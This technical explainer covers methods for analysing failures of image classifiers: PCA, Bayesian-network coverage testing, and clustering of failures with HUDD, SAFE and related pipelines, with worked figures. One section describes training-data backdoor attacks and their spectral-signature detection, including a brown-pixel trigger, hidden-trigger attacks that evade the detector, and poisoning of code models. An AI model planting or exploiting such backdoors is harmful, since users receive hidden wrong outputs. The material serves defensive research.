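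Standardising the features, which means dividing each by its standard deviation, gives both a variance of 1. Brightness no longer dominates, but if the features are uncorrelated, the variance is now the same in every direction, so PCA can't single one out. In a real sample the correlation is rarely exactly zero, and even a correlation of 0.01 aligns the components with the two diagonals, with eigenvalues of 1.01 and 0.99, making each component an equal mixture of brightness and openness. In another sample the correlation might be −0.01, which would reverse the order of the two diagonals.

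Standardised PCA still doesn't use failure data, and it gives more weight to whatever many features measure. If the engineer adds nine more measures of lighting, and all ten have pairwise correlations of 0.9, the first component has an eigenvalue of 9.1 out of a total of 11. This lighting component then accounts for 83% of the variance, and openness accounts for 9%.

### Loadings, concepts and plots

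A component's loadings are the entries of its eigenvector, which give the weight of each feature in the component. For example, a component of four standardised features might have loadings of 0.70 for brightness, 0.64 for contrast, 0.10 for eye openness and −0.30 for head angle. An image scores high on this component if it is bright and has strong contrast, and somewhat lower if the driver's head is turned. The overall sign is arbitrary, so reversing the signs of all four loadings gives the same component. With standardised features, multiplying a loading by the square root of the eigenvalue gives the correlation between the feature and the component. If the eigenvalue is 1.9, the correlation is 0.96 for brightness and −0.41 for head angle. Naming this component "lighting" would therefore leave out the contribution of head angle.

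Components often don't match human concepts because they must be at right angles to one another. If drivers tend to wear sunglasses in bright light, the first component of those two standardised features is their sum and the second is their difference, which contrasts sunglasses in dim light with bare eyes in bright light. People don't normally use that concept. A concept may also be non-linear. If a model fails when the head is turned far to either side, the failures lie at both ends of a component and their average score may be close to zero.

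Loadings are harder to interpret in a hidden layer because the features are unnamed neurons, and a small digit classifier may have 5,408 of them in its first layer. Analysts usually look instead at the inputs that score highest and lowest on a component and guess how the two groups differ.

Plots of the first two components can also be misleading. For example, two equal-sized groups of failures might coincide on the first two components, which have variances of 25 and 16, but be centred at −3 and 3 on the third. If each group has a variance of 1 on the third component, that component's total variance is 10. A plot of the first two components then preserves 80% of the variance of all three but shows a single cloud, even though the groups' centres are six standard deviations apart on the third. Projecting points onto principal components can shorten the distances between them but never lengthen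 them. Points that are far apart in the plot are therefore far apart in the full space, but points that are close in the plot may not be close in the full space.

### From components to a Bayesian network

Researchers at the University of Liverpool use PCA to summarise what happens inside a network. Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, argue that tests should exercise the features that a network has learned, not its individual neurons. They take the components of each hidden layer as those features and link them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows and probability tables show how each variable depends on others. They build it as follows:

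1. They run the training inputs through the neural network and record the neuron values at selected layers.
2. They apply PCA or independent component analysis (ICA) to each layer and keep a few components. ICA looks for directions along which the scores are as statistically independent as possible, and these need not be at right angles.
3. They divide each component into intervals. These may have equal widths or contain equal numbers of training inputs, or the boundaries may lie where training inputs are sparse. An optional extra interval at each end covers values beyond the range of the training inputs.
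4. They draw an arrow from every component of one layer to every component of the next selected layer.
5. They fill in the probability tables by counting how often each combination of intervals occurs.

The doctoral thesis *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction* (Alshareef, 2023) gives an example with three components per layer and three intervals per component. When all three components of one layer are in their first interval, the probabilities that a component of the next layer is in its first, second or third interval are 0.305, 0.020 and 0.675, respectively.

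That table has 27 combinations of parent intervals and 81 entries. With five components per layer and five intervals each, a table has 3,125 combinations and 15,625 entries. Alshareef fits the tables to 20,000 training images. A table of this size would have only about six images per combination, so many of its probabilities are rough estimates.

### Coverage and test generation

The Bayesian network provides two measures of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the components. Feature coverage is the share of intervals that the tests reach, averaged over the components. Feature-dependence coverage is the corresponding share of entries in the tables that link one layer to the next. An interval or entry counts as covered if its probability is at least a small threshold ε. Alshareef sets ε to 10⁻⁸, so a single test image in an interval is enough to cover it.

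Berthier and colleagues work through a case with three layers, two components per layer and two intervals per component. The tests reach all 12 intervals, so feature coverage is 100%. Each of the four components in the second and third layers has a table of eight entries. Two of the tables are fully covered and the other two each lack one entry, so feature-dependence coverage is

(1 + 1 + 7/8 + 7/8) / 4 = 15/16, or about 94%.

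To reach an uncovered interval, the tool DeepConcolic starts from an existing test image whose score is close to that interval. It then solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with only linear constraints, to find an image whose score should fall in the interval while keeping the largest change to any pixel as small as possible. This is possible because a PCA or ICA score is a weighted sum of neuron values. If the new image is close enough to the original but the network gives it a different label, the tool has found a failure.

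Berthier and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier with about 98% accuracy. They did 360 runs for each coverage measure, each starting from 10, 100 or 1,000 correctly classified digits and lasting up to 100 iterations. For feature coverage, between 10% and 60% of the iterations produced a new test. Coverage rose in steps separated by long plateaus, and producing more tests did not reliably increase it. One reason is that the linear program is only approximate, so a generated image often misses the target interval and may end up further from it than the original was.

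Most failures appeared in the first 30 to 40 iterations, and most came from runs that included the extra intervals beyond the range of the training data. This suggests unusual component values are a good place to look for failures. However, Berthier and colleagues did not compare the number of failures with the number found by random search, so the benefit of using components remains uncertain.

In Alshareef's experiments on classifiers of clothing and everyday objects, 254 of 256 runs did not reach full coverage after 100 iterations, and the typical final coverage was about 87%. She then weighted each component by how sensitive the Bayesian network was to moving inputs to a neighbouring interval of that component. In one pair of runs, unweighted coverage rose from 81% to 84% with 26 new tests, one of them a failure. Weighted coverage rose from 84% to 90% with 30 new tests, three of them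 failures. Across her experiments, the two versions found similar numbers of failures, and a higher weighted percentage partly reflects the different way of counting coverage.

Coverage measures only the components that the analyst kept. If a driver-monitoring network represents eye openness mainly in a discarded component, a test set could reach 100% coverage without any images of closed eyes.

### Rare inputs and shifted data

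The same tables can serve as a monitor while the neural network is in use. Multiplying the table entries for an input's intervals gives the probability of that combination of intervals, and Berthier and colleagues propose to flag any input with a probability of zero. The monitor cannot flag an input that was used to fit the tables, and Berthier and colleagues did not test how well it works on new inputs. With about six training images per combination, some ordinary inputs will produce combinations that no training image happened to produce, and the monitor will flag those inputs too. It will also miss failures on common kinds of input.

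Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*, tested a related use, detecting a shift in the data. They kept three components from each of three layers in two classifiers, one for digits and one for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered 10,000 test images with each of six adversarial attacks and compared the images' probabilities under the Bayesian network before and after. The distance measures they highlight revealed a shift for every attack, except in some cases with two attacks designed by Carlini and Wagner. PCA, ICA and a non-linear form of PCA gave similar results, but how they divided the components into intervals made a clear difference.

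These distances compare each altered image with its original, which a deployed monitor would not have. The experiment shows that the components respond to attacks, but not that the monitor could recognise an altered image without the original.

### How much a few components retain

Alshareef and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian network does not relate the components to the neural network's decisions. In her thesis, Alshareef added a node for the class label and used the Bayesian network as a classifier. The table gives its accuracy on 10,000 test images of digits (MNIST) and of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), with components from three layers:

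| Components per layer | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.91% | 71.49% |
| 4 | 91.66% | 78.16% |
| 5 | 97.67% | 87.98% |
| Original neural network | 97.78% | 89.03% |

Five components per layer thus retain almost everything needed to recognise a digit. On CIFAR-10, the best Bayesian network reached only 63.02%, compared with 81.04% for the neural network. This Bayesian network had three components per layer. Its label table depended on all nine components at once, so Alshareef considered anything larger too computationally demanding to run.

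On MNIST, the neural network misclassified 222 test images and the best Bayesian network misclassified 233, but these could be largely different images. The components may contain enough information to identify most digits without capturing what makes the neural network fail on a few of them. A more relevant test would be whether the components predict which images the neural network gets wrong.

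### Finding corrupted training data

The leading component does expose a fault in one setting. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used it to find training images that an attacker had corrupted to create a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network misclassify any input with a certain mark. In one example, the attacker adds a brown pixel to photographs of cars, labels them as cats and puts them in the training data. The trained network is as accurate as usual on ordinary images but classifies most cars with the brown pixel as cats.

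The detection method trains a network on the corrupted data and then examines one class at a time. It takes the embeddings R(x) of all images labelled as cats, for example, subtracts their mean R̄, and computes the top singular vector v of the resulting table, which is its first principal component. The score of image i is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

The method removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch.

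Tran and colleagues tried 18 backdoors on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. When the attacker added 500 corrupted images, at most 7 remained after the removal step. With 250 corrupted images, none remained in half of the cases, but 57 remained in the worst case. In that worst case, the share of marked images that the network assigned to the attacker's class still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

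They also proved a condition under which the method works. If σ² is an upper limit on the variance of both clean and corrupted embeddings in any direction, and ε is the share of corrupted images in the class, it is enough that the distance between the two groups' means is at least

σ √(6/ε).

This is 7.7σ for a share of 10% and 11σ for a share of 5%. At 7.7σ, the corrupted group adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 60σ² = 5.4σ² to the variance along the line between the means, so it dominates the first component. The night images in the pedestrian example were only 3 standard deviations away and made up 2% of the data.

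Corrupted images can end up so far away because the mark alone predicts the attacker's label, so training strengthens the network's response to it. The same method failed on raw pixels, where the mark is only a tiny part of the image. A performance insufficiency may have the opposite effect on the embeddings. If a driver-monitoring network fails because it hardly responds to eye openness, the variance due to openness is probably small in its hidden layers.

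The method requires an upper limit on the number of corrupted images and removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a limit of 500, it discards 750 images even from a class with no corrupted images. Small shares of corrupted data are also a problem. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, reports attacks that always succeeded with only 1% of the data corrupted. If 1% of a class is corrupted, the condition requires a distance of 24.5σ, although detection may still work at shorter distances.

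Attackers can also keep the two groups close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on corrupted images that had no visible mark and whose embeddings hardly differed from those of clean images. Of 800 images, 100 were corrupted. The method was given the class to examine and could flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the corrupted images, and in the best case almost half. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 17.

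## HUDD and SAFE: clustering the images a model gets wrong

HUDD and SAFE, two methods from the University of Luxembourg, start from the images that a model got wrong, unlike PCA on a whole dataset. They group similar images and treat each group as a root cause cluster. An engineer then looks at a few images from each group to find out why the model failed.

The researchers worked with IEE, a company that makes sensors for car interiors, and tried both methods on six neural networks. Four recognise gaze direction, closed eyes (a sign of drowsiness), head pose and the positions of facial features. These four use computer-generated faces, so the researchers could look up the simulator settings for each image, such as the head angle. The other two recognise traffic signs and eyeglasses in real photographs.

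### HUDD: comparing what the network relied on

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, reasoned that two images probably fail for the same reason if the network relied on the same neurons both times. To find these neurons, HUDD uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the network's chosen answer and passes it back layer by layer. In a fully connected layer, neuron i receives the relevance

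Rᵢ = Σₗ (zᵢₗ / Σₖ zₖₗ) Rₗ, with zᵢₗ = aᵢ wᵢₗ⁺,

where l runs over the neurons of the next layer, k over the neurons of the same layer as i, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢₗ⁺ is the weight of its connection to l, with negative weights counted as zero. Suppose a neuron with relevance 0.8 has two inputs. One has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3, which gives z = 0.6, and the other has an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.2, which gives z = 0.2. The first input receives three quarters of the relevance, or 0.6, and the second receives 0.2. The relevance values of all neurons in a layer form that layer's heatmap.

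HUDD then proceeds as follows:

1. It computes a heatmap at each layer for every failing image and rescales the values so that they run from 0 to 1 within each layer.
2. It measures the Euclidean distance between every pair of heatmaps from the same layer.
3. It clusters the images separately for each layer. Every image starts as its own cluster, and HUDD repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters.
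4. It picks the number of clusters beyond which further splitting hardly makes them tighter.
5. It keeps the clusters from the layer where they are tightest.

The measure of tightness in the last two steps is

(1/K) Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) dⱼ,

where K is the number of clusters, nⱼ/n is the share of the images in cluster j, and dⱼ is the mean distance between pairs of images in that cluster. Lower values are better. If clusters of 60 and 40 images have mean distances of 2 and 3, the weighted average distance is 2.4 and the measure is 1.2. A layer with four clusters and the same average of 2.4 gets 0.6, so dividing by K favours layers with many clusters. Small layers also have an advantage. In AlexNet, the design of most of these networks, one layer's heatmap has 43,264 values and another's has 4,096. If individual values differ by similar amounts in both, distances in the larger layer are about three times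 as long. The winning layer is therefore not necessarily the one that best separates causes.

The clusters for the gaze network nevertheless made sense. The network chooses from eight directions, such as top left and bottom centre. In two of the clusters that Fahmy and colleagues describe, the pupil was barely visible, and in two others the gaze was close to the border between two directions. A fifth contained eyes looking at the centre, which is not one of the eight directions. The network labelled some of these eyes top left and others top centre. Grouping the failures by the label the network gave would have split this cluster and mixed part of it with borderline cases also labelled top centre.

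These groups need different remedies. More training images may help with borderline gazes, but the network needs a new output class for eyes looking at the centre. Some of the eyes with hidden pupils came from unrealistic face positions, and the remedy for those is a better simulator.

### SAFE: clustering without access to the model

HUDD needs access to the inside of the network, which a company that buys a finished model may not have. Its heatmaps also take a lot of memory and time to compute. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents SAFE, which replaces the heatmaps with features from VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. For the gaze network, the heatmaps took 65 minutes to compute and used about a thousand times as much memory as SAFE's features. SAFE extracted the features for each of the six networks in at most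 three and a half minutes.

SAFE's clusters therefore reflect what VGG-16 registers in the images, whether or not the network under test responds to it.

SAFE reduces the features with PCA and clusters them with DBSCAN. To choose the radius ε, it measures the distance from each failing image to its nearest neighbour and plots these distances in ascending order. The curve usually rises slowly at first and then steeply, and SAFE sets ε to the distance at the bend. It runs DBSCAN with this ε and several values of MinPts, and keeps the result with the highest silhouette index.

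This procedure needs no knowledge of the causes, but it bases ε on the distance to a single nearest neighbour, whereas a core point needs MinPts images within ε. A common alternative is to plot the distance to a more remote neighbour, such as the eighth if MinPts is 9. With SAFE's rule, ε can be so small that few images are core points. Across ten trainings of the head-pose network, a median of only 22% of the failures were core points, compared with 90% for the drowsiness network. The others were at the edges of clusters or were noise, and Attaoui and colleagues do not report how many were noise.

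SAFE does not show the engineer the images it labels as noise. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of ten failing images in which the eye is in an unusual position. If these images lie close together, they form a cluster when MinPts is 10 or less, but become noise when it is 11. The engineer may then never learn of this rare kind of failure.

### The head-pose example

The head-pose network sorts pictures of a driver's head into nine poses. It was wrong on 1,580 of 2,825 test images, an accuracy of 44%. (The worked example in the paper gives 88.03%, but this is the drowsiness network's accuracy, and the paper's own table lists 44.07% for head pose.)

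VGG-16 turns the failures into a table with 1,580 rows and 512 columns, and PCA reduces the columns to 256. Attaoui and colleagues had tried every power of two from 2 to 256 components on their networks and found that 256 gave the best silhouette index. Because 256 was the largest number they tried, keeping more components might have worked as well or better. Keeping half of the components at least makes PCA less likely to discard a low-variance direction that matters for failure.

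The bend in the distance plot gave an ε of 0.9, and the silhouette index was highest with MinPts at 9. With these settings, DBSCAN produced 20 clusters. An engineer who looks at five images from each cluster inspects 100 images instead of 1,580.

In one of the clusters, the driver's head was turned so far that one eye was hidden, and in another the opposite eye was hidden. Two more contained heads close to the border between two poses, which were missing from the training images. Attaoui and colleagues distinguish four kinds of cause across their networks:

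- borderline cases, such as a head turned almost far enough to count as another pose
- gaps in the training set
- missing output classes, such as eyes looking at the centre
- limits of the simulator, such as unlikely face positions

Failures of the last kind may never occur in a real car.

The number of clusters depends heavily on the method, so it is a poor estimate of the number of causes of failure. For the eyeglasses network, SAFE found 2 clusters in each of its ten runs, while HUDD found 14. For the drowsiness network, SAFE found a median of 26 and HUDD again found 14.

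### Checking the clusters against simulator settings

The researchers knew the simulator settings, so they could test whether clusters corresponded to plausible causes. They listed values at which they expected failures, such as a fully turned head or an angle on the border between two poses. A cluster passed if, within the cluster, one of these settings had less than half the variance it had among all failures and an average close to a listed value.

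HUDD passed for 15 of its 17 head-pose clusters (88%), and SAFE passed for a median of 90%. Both passed for about 86% of the gaze clusters. For drowsiness, SAFE passed for all its clusters and HUDD for 57%. SAFE's clusters also covered more of the listed values, although SAFE had more clusters. For head pose, for example, they covered 80% of the values, compared with 60% for HUDD's.

The test is fairly easy to pass. An average counts as close if its distance from a listed value is less than a quarter of the interval between neighbouring listed values. This applies at both ends of the interval, so half of all possible averages qualify. A cluster with a random average head angle would therefore pass half the time, or 75% of the time if both the horizontal and vertical angles varied little within it. The drowsiness results suggest that SAFE's clusters are more uniform than HUDD's, but a rate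 near 90% for head pose is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Inspecting five images per cluster

Someone still has to name what the images in a cluster share. Attaoui and colleagues asked 19 doctoral students to do this for three clusters each, one shown with 5 images, one with 10 and one with 15. The students chose from prepared descriptions, such as a face turned between the middle and the left of the image, and could also choose "None of the above".

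With five images, 17 of the 19 students (89%) answered correctly, compared with 16 (84%) for ten and 14 (74%) for fifteen, but the differences were not statistically significant. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that larger samples are more tiring and more likely to include an image that does not fit the cluster. Five images seem to be enough for this task, but choosing from a list is easier than describing a cluster unaided. A correct answer also meant only that the student had picked the property the researchers expected, which may not be what made the network fail.

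Naming can be partly automated when a simulator is available. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (2022) describes *SEDE*, which derives explicit rules from HUDD's clusters and is covered in a later section.

### Retraining from clusters

The clusters can also guide the choice of new training images, which saves effort if people have to label them. The engineer provides a pool of unlabelled images, and both methods select those that most resemble known failures. The planned number is

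N = 0.3 × (size of the test set) × (1 − accuracy),

which is 30% of the number of failures, or 474 for the head-pose network.

SAFE assigns each new image to the cluster with the nearest core point. It then selects the closest images from every cluster, in proportion to how many new images the cluster received. HUDD instead sets each cluster's quota by its share of the known failures. After people label the selected images, HUDD duplicates some at random until all clusters are the same size, so that rare causes of failure are represented as often as common ones. Both methods retrain the network on the original training set plus the new images.

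Attaoui and colleagues compared the methods with a baseline that selected a similar number of images at random. The table shows accuracy on the test set, averaged over ten runs of each method:

| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Drowsiness | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.30% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
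| Facial features | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

SAFE was the most accurate on all six networks, and its advantage over HUDD was statistically significant on all but the eyeglasses network. But random images provided most of the improvement. On head pose, they added 22.2 percentage points of accuracy, and SAFE added another 3.3.

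A second baseline labelled random images and kept only those the network got wrong. It reached 66.73% on head pose, although Fahmy and colleagues report that it found an average of only 12.7 such images among the 481 it labelled. That seems too few to explain a gain of more than 22 points. Retraining continues from the network's existing weights, so the extra training may also have helped. Neither study included a control network that received the extra training without new images.

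The 12.7 images also conflict with an assumption behind the formula for N, that the network fails as often on the new images as on the test set. It failed on about 3% of the new images and 56% of the test images.

HUDD and SAFE had another advantage over random selection because they selected images that resembled failures in the test set, and the researchers then measured accuracy on that same test set. The difference might have been smaller on a new test set.

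### A shared property is not a proven cause

Two of HUDD's head-pose clusters matched none of the listed simulator values. In both, the faces had visible white teeth, which were absent from the training images. The teeth may have confused the network, since they stand out in greyscale pictures, but the images may share an expression or a head position that matters more. An engineer could test this by rendering the same heads with closed mouths. If the network still failed, the teeth would not be the cause.

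A cause shared by every failure is even harder to see. The head-pose network was right on 94% of its training images, which showed six computer-generated people, but on only 44% of the test images, which showed a seventh. Fahmy and colleagues partly attribute the low accuracy to the unfamiliar face. Clustering groups the failing images by how they differ, such as in the angle of the head, so it can't single out a face that appears in all of them.

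Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge that SAFE has no mechanism for determining the underlying cause of a failure. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), a later comparison of clustering methods covered in the next section, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues add that nobody can objectively show that a cluster has captured a cause. For instance, people may disagree about whether an image is too dark. They therefore created failures with injected causes.

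Retraining can partly test whether the images in a cluster fail for the same reason. If they do, training the network on some of them should correct the others. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) describes this test on two networks that classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The researchers clustered the misclassified images using their VGG-16 features, their correct class and the network's wrong answer. They then added 85% of one cluster to the training set, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%. They did this five times for each of the ten largest clusters.

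The original networks had been wrong on all of these images. After retraining, the two networks were right on an average of 67% and 69% of the held-out images from the same cluster, but on only 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. The clusters therefore grouped failures that the same new data tends to correct. This doesn't show what the network had been missing, because retraining on some images would probably improve results on similar-looking images of the same class, whatever the cause of the failures. The test left out the smaller clusters, which are more likely to contain rare failures.

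Researchers still use clusters as a stand-in for faults. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, count each cluster of wrong predictions as one fault when they compare ways of choosing test inputs, which include text and Android apps. *CAFD* (2026) takes the same approach. These counts are useful for checking whether a test set keeps finding the same kind of failure, but they depend on the features and the clustering settings.

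### The missing denominator

HUDD and SAFE cluster only the images that the network gets wrong, so a cluster doesn't show how often the network fails on images of that kind. Suppose a cluster contains 90 failures in which the driver's head is turned to the left. The failure rate is 90% if the test set has 100 images with the head turned left, and 0.9% if it has 10,000, but HUDD and SAFE would produce the same cluster in both cases.

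The images in a large cluster may even share a feature that does not make failure more likely. The head-pose network fails on 56% of all test images. If 161 images show a head turned to the left and 90 of them fail, the group's failure rate is also 56%. The 90 failures may still form a compact cluster because the images look alike, and an engineer who sees only the failures could easily conclude that turning left causes them.

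If the test set has labels, an engineer can easily estimate the failure rate in the region around a cluster. The engineer runs the correctly classified images through VGG-16 and the same PCA, counts how many lie within ε of the cluster's core points, and divides the cluster's failures by all the images in that region. The engineer can then compare this rate with the rate for the whole test set. The estimate will tend to be too high, because DBSCAN places clusters where failures happen to be dense. A second set of images, not used for clustering, gives a less biased estimate.

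As with DeepHyperion's cells, an engineer also needs to know how common the condition is in actual use. Cluster size is a poor guide to this because the simulators draw many of their settings evenly from a range.

Attaoui and colleagues (2023) leave engineers to judge how likely and how dangerous each situation is. For example, a bag in a child seat may be common, but mistaking it for a child only causes a false alarm. A misread gaze, though it may be rarer, can prevent the car from detecting that the driver is not watching the road.

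## A comparison of 99 clustering pipelines with known causes of failure

To measure how well clusters capture the causes of failure, the Luxembourg group later made six models fail in known ways and compared 99 pipelines. Each pipeline combined a feature extractor, an optional dimensionality reduction method and a clustering algorithm. The group first described the experiment in a 2023 preprint, *DNN Explanation for Safety Analysis*, and Attaoui and colleagues published the final version in a software engineering journal in June 2024.

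### Models, causes and pipelines

Three of the models recognise head pose, gaze direction and drowsiness, as in the earlier experiments. The other three predict a car's steering angle, detect a child left alone in a car, and locate cars in an image. IEE, the maker of car sensors, provided two of the six.

The researchers altered images in nine ways that resemble problems that could occur in real camera images, such as blur, darkness, a mask over the face or an unfamiliar object. When an altered image makes a model fail, the researchers know which alteration it contains. They use this information only to score the clusters afterwards and never give it to the clustering algorithm. Altering the images themselves also lets them decide how many of the failures each cause accounts for.

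The 99 pipelines combine eleven ways of extracting features, three options for reducing them (PCA, UMAP or neither) and three clustering algorithms. Most of the extractors are networks pre-trained on ImageNet, including VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3. The researchers used each of these networks with and without fine-tuning (further training on images from the task). The remaining extractors are heatmaps like HUDD's and an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from it.

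The clustering algorithms are k-means, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN. HDBSCAN extends DBSCAN to many radii and keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of them, so it can find dense and sparse clusters in the same data.

### Purity and coverage

The purity of a cluster is the share of its images that have the cluster's most common cause of failure. Coverage is the share of causes that have their own cluster, which in the main experiment means a cluster where at least 90% of the images have that cause.

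Suppose a pipeline sorts 200 failing images with four injected causes as follows:

| | Blur | Darkness | Mask | Object | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Cluster B | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 93% |
| Cluster C | 0 | 57 | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Cluster D | 0 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Noise | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 | |

The average purity of the four clusters is 87%. Blur and darkness have clusters of their own, but the mask and the object do not, because each makes up less than 90% of cluster D. Coverage is therefore 2 out of 4, or 50%.

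Low purity makes a cluster hard to interpret, and low coverage means that an engineer may never learn about a cause. Neither measure penalises a pipeline for splitting one cause over several clusters, as happens with blur here. A pipeline that put each image in its own cluster would have perfect purity and coverage but save the engineer no work. Both measures also exclude the images in the noise row, so a pipeline could discard most of the failures and still score well.

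### The best pipelines

Attaoui and colleagues recommend a pipeline that takes features from VGG-16 without fine-tuning, reduces them with UMAP and clusters them with DBSCAN. It averaged 94.3% purity and 96.7% coverage. Clusters based on ResNet-50 were slightly purer, and a pipeline with Inception-V3 covered every cause, but the researchers preferred VGG-16 because it did best with rare causes.

A purity of 94.3% is high enough for the usual way of inspecting clusters. If an engineer looks at five random images from such a cluster, all five share the cluster's most common cause about 75% of the time (0.943⁵), and most of the other samples contain only one image with a different cause. At a purity of 60%, all five would share that cause only 8% of the time.

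The best pipeline would probably score somewhat lower on a new model. The researchers chose it from 99 pipelines and reported its results on the same six models they used to choose it, so part of its lead over similar pipelines may be luck.

### Why fine-tuning and heatmaps did worse

Fine-tuning a network on images from the task may make its features less useful for clustering failures. A network fine-tuned to recognise head pose, for example, learns to give the same answer for a bright image and a dark one, so it may discard information about brightness. If darkness causes the failures, the clustering depends on that information. A network trained only on ImageNet is less likely to have discarded it.

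*An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect. The researchers clustered 26 labelled image datasets using networks trained only on ImageNet. Some of these networks had learned without labels, for instance by matching different views of the same photograph. Fine-tuning these to recognise the ImageNet classes improved their clusters of ordinary photographs by about 11 percentage points, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement with the labels. But it lowered the score by almost 6 points on images very unlike ImageNet, such as faces, satellite pictures and tumour tissue.

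Heatmaps have a different problem, because an injected cause can spoil an image without much changing which neurons the model relies on. For example, a gaze model may rely on the pupil and eyelid whether the image is sharp or blurred. Blur and darkness also affect the whole image, so there is no specific location for a heatmap to highlight. In the paper on SAFE, Attaoui and colleagues add that only a few of a layer's thousands of neurons may matter for a given failure. When a distance sums the differences over all of them, many tiny differences can outweigh the few important ones.

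### UMAP, PCA and the number of dimensions

None of the pipelines with the highest purity or coverage used PCA. For pipelines with pre-trained features and no fine-tuning, *DNN Explanation for Safety Analysis* gives a median coverage of 85% with UMAP and 55% with PCA or no dimensionality reduction.

The paper's detailed results suggest a smaller advantage for UMAP. Medians calculated from them are about 72% with UMAP, 68% with no reduction and 42% with PCA.

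UMAP helped most with DBSCAN, whereas pipelines with HDBSCAN did better without it. A likely reason is that UMAP links each point to a fixed number of neighbours, however far away they are. This tends to even out the density, which suits DBSCAN because it uses a single radius. HDBSCAN can already handle groups of different density, so it benefits less.

In this experiment, PCA reduced the features to 10 dimensions and UMAP to 2, but SAFE keeps 256 principal components. PCA's poor results therefore come from a much more drastic reduction than SAFE's. Ten components can easily omit a direction that has little variance but separates two causes, and the better results without any reduction suggest that this happened. A fairer test of PCA would include 50, 100 and 256 components.

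Lowe and colleagues provide independent support for UMAP. They tuned their pipelines on ImageNet and applied them to the other datasets without retuning. UMAP gave the best clusters of pre-trained features for every algorithm except spectral clustering, which already includes a similar reduction, and it worked about equally well with 5 to 200 dimensions. PCA was usually best only for raw pixels and untrained networks. Unlike the Luxembourg group, they found that UMAP also helped HDBSCAN. However, their labels were categories such as object classes and species, not causes of failure.

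More recently, Zhang and colleagues recommended the same combination, UMAP and DBSCAN, for grouping the failures of image, text and malware classifiers, with a different feature extractor for each kind of data. They did not know the true causes of the failures either. They chose their pipelines with the silhouette index and a similar score for density-based clusters, then checked them by retraining the models on single clusters.

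### What the silhouette index can miss

Attaoui and colleagues also used the silhouette index when they designed SAFE. They compared several methods of dimensionality reduction by this index, found PCA and UMAP about equally good, and chose PCA because it was much faster. When the researchers later compared clusters with known causes of failure, pipelines with UMAP performed clearly better.

Because the later experiment used other failures and far fewer principal components, the silhouette index may not be solely responsible for the difference. But it is easy to see how the index can favour the wrong clusters. Suppose the failing images show two drivers, half of each driver's images are too dark and the other half are blurred. The four combinations are equally common, and the mean distances between images are:

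- 3 for the same driver and the same cause
- 4 for the same driver and different causes
- 10 for different drivers, whatever the causes

If the algorithm makes one cluster per driver, an image's mean distance to its own cluster is (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 and its mean distance to the other cluster is 10, so the silhouette is (10 − 3.5)/10 = 0.65. If it makes one cluster per cause, the distances are (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5 and (4 + 10)/2 = 7, and the silhouette is 0.07. If it makes four clusters, one for each combination of driver and cause, the silhouette is (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25.

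| Clusters | Silhouette | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per driver | 0.65 | 50% | 0% |
| One per cause | 0.07 | 100% | 100% |
| One per combination | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |

An analyst who maximises the silhouette index would choose the clusters that reveal neither cause. The index is highest when images are grouped by whatever separates them most strongly in the embedding, which here is the driver's face. Lowe and colleagues saw something similar with photographs of house numbers, where the clusters seemed to follow the colour and font of the digits more than the digits themselves.

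Lowe and colleagues found that silhouette scores correlated with agreement with the true labels across their datasets and networks, especially when they computed the silhouette after UMAP. They consider it a good substitute when labels are unavailable, but advise checking it against a small labelled sample. *DISEIL* (2026), a method for choosing which demonstrations to give a robot that learns by imitation, found a similar pattern. In three settings, its clusters of failures had silhouettes of 0.56 to 0.64 and purities of 0.84 to 0.91, and the setting with the highest silhouette also had the highest purity. But there were only three settings, and a model that is part of the system assigned the causes of failure.

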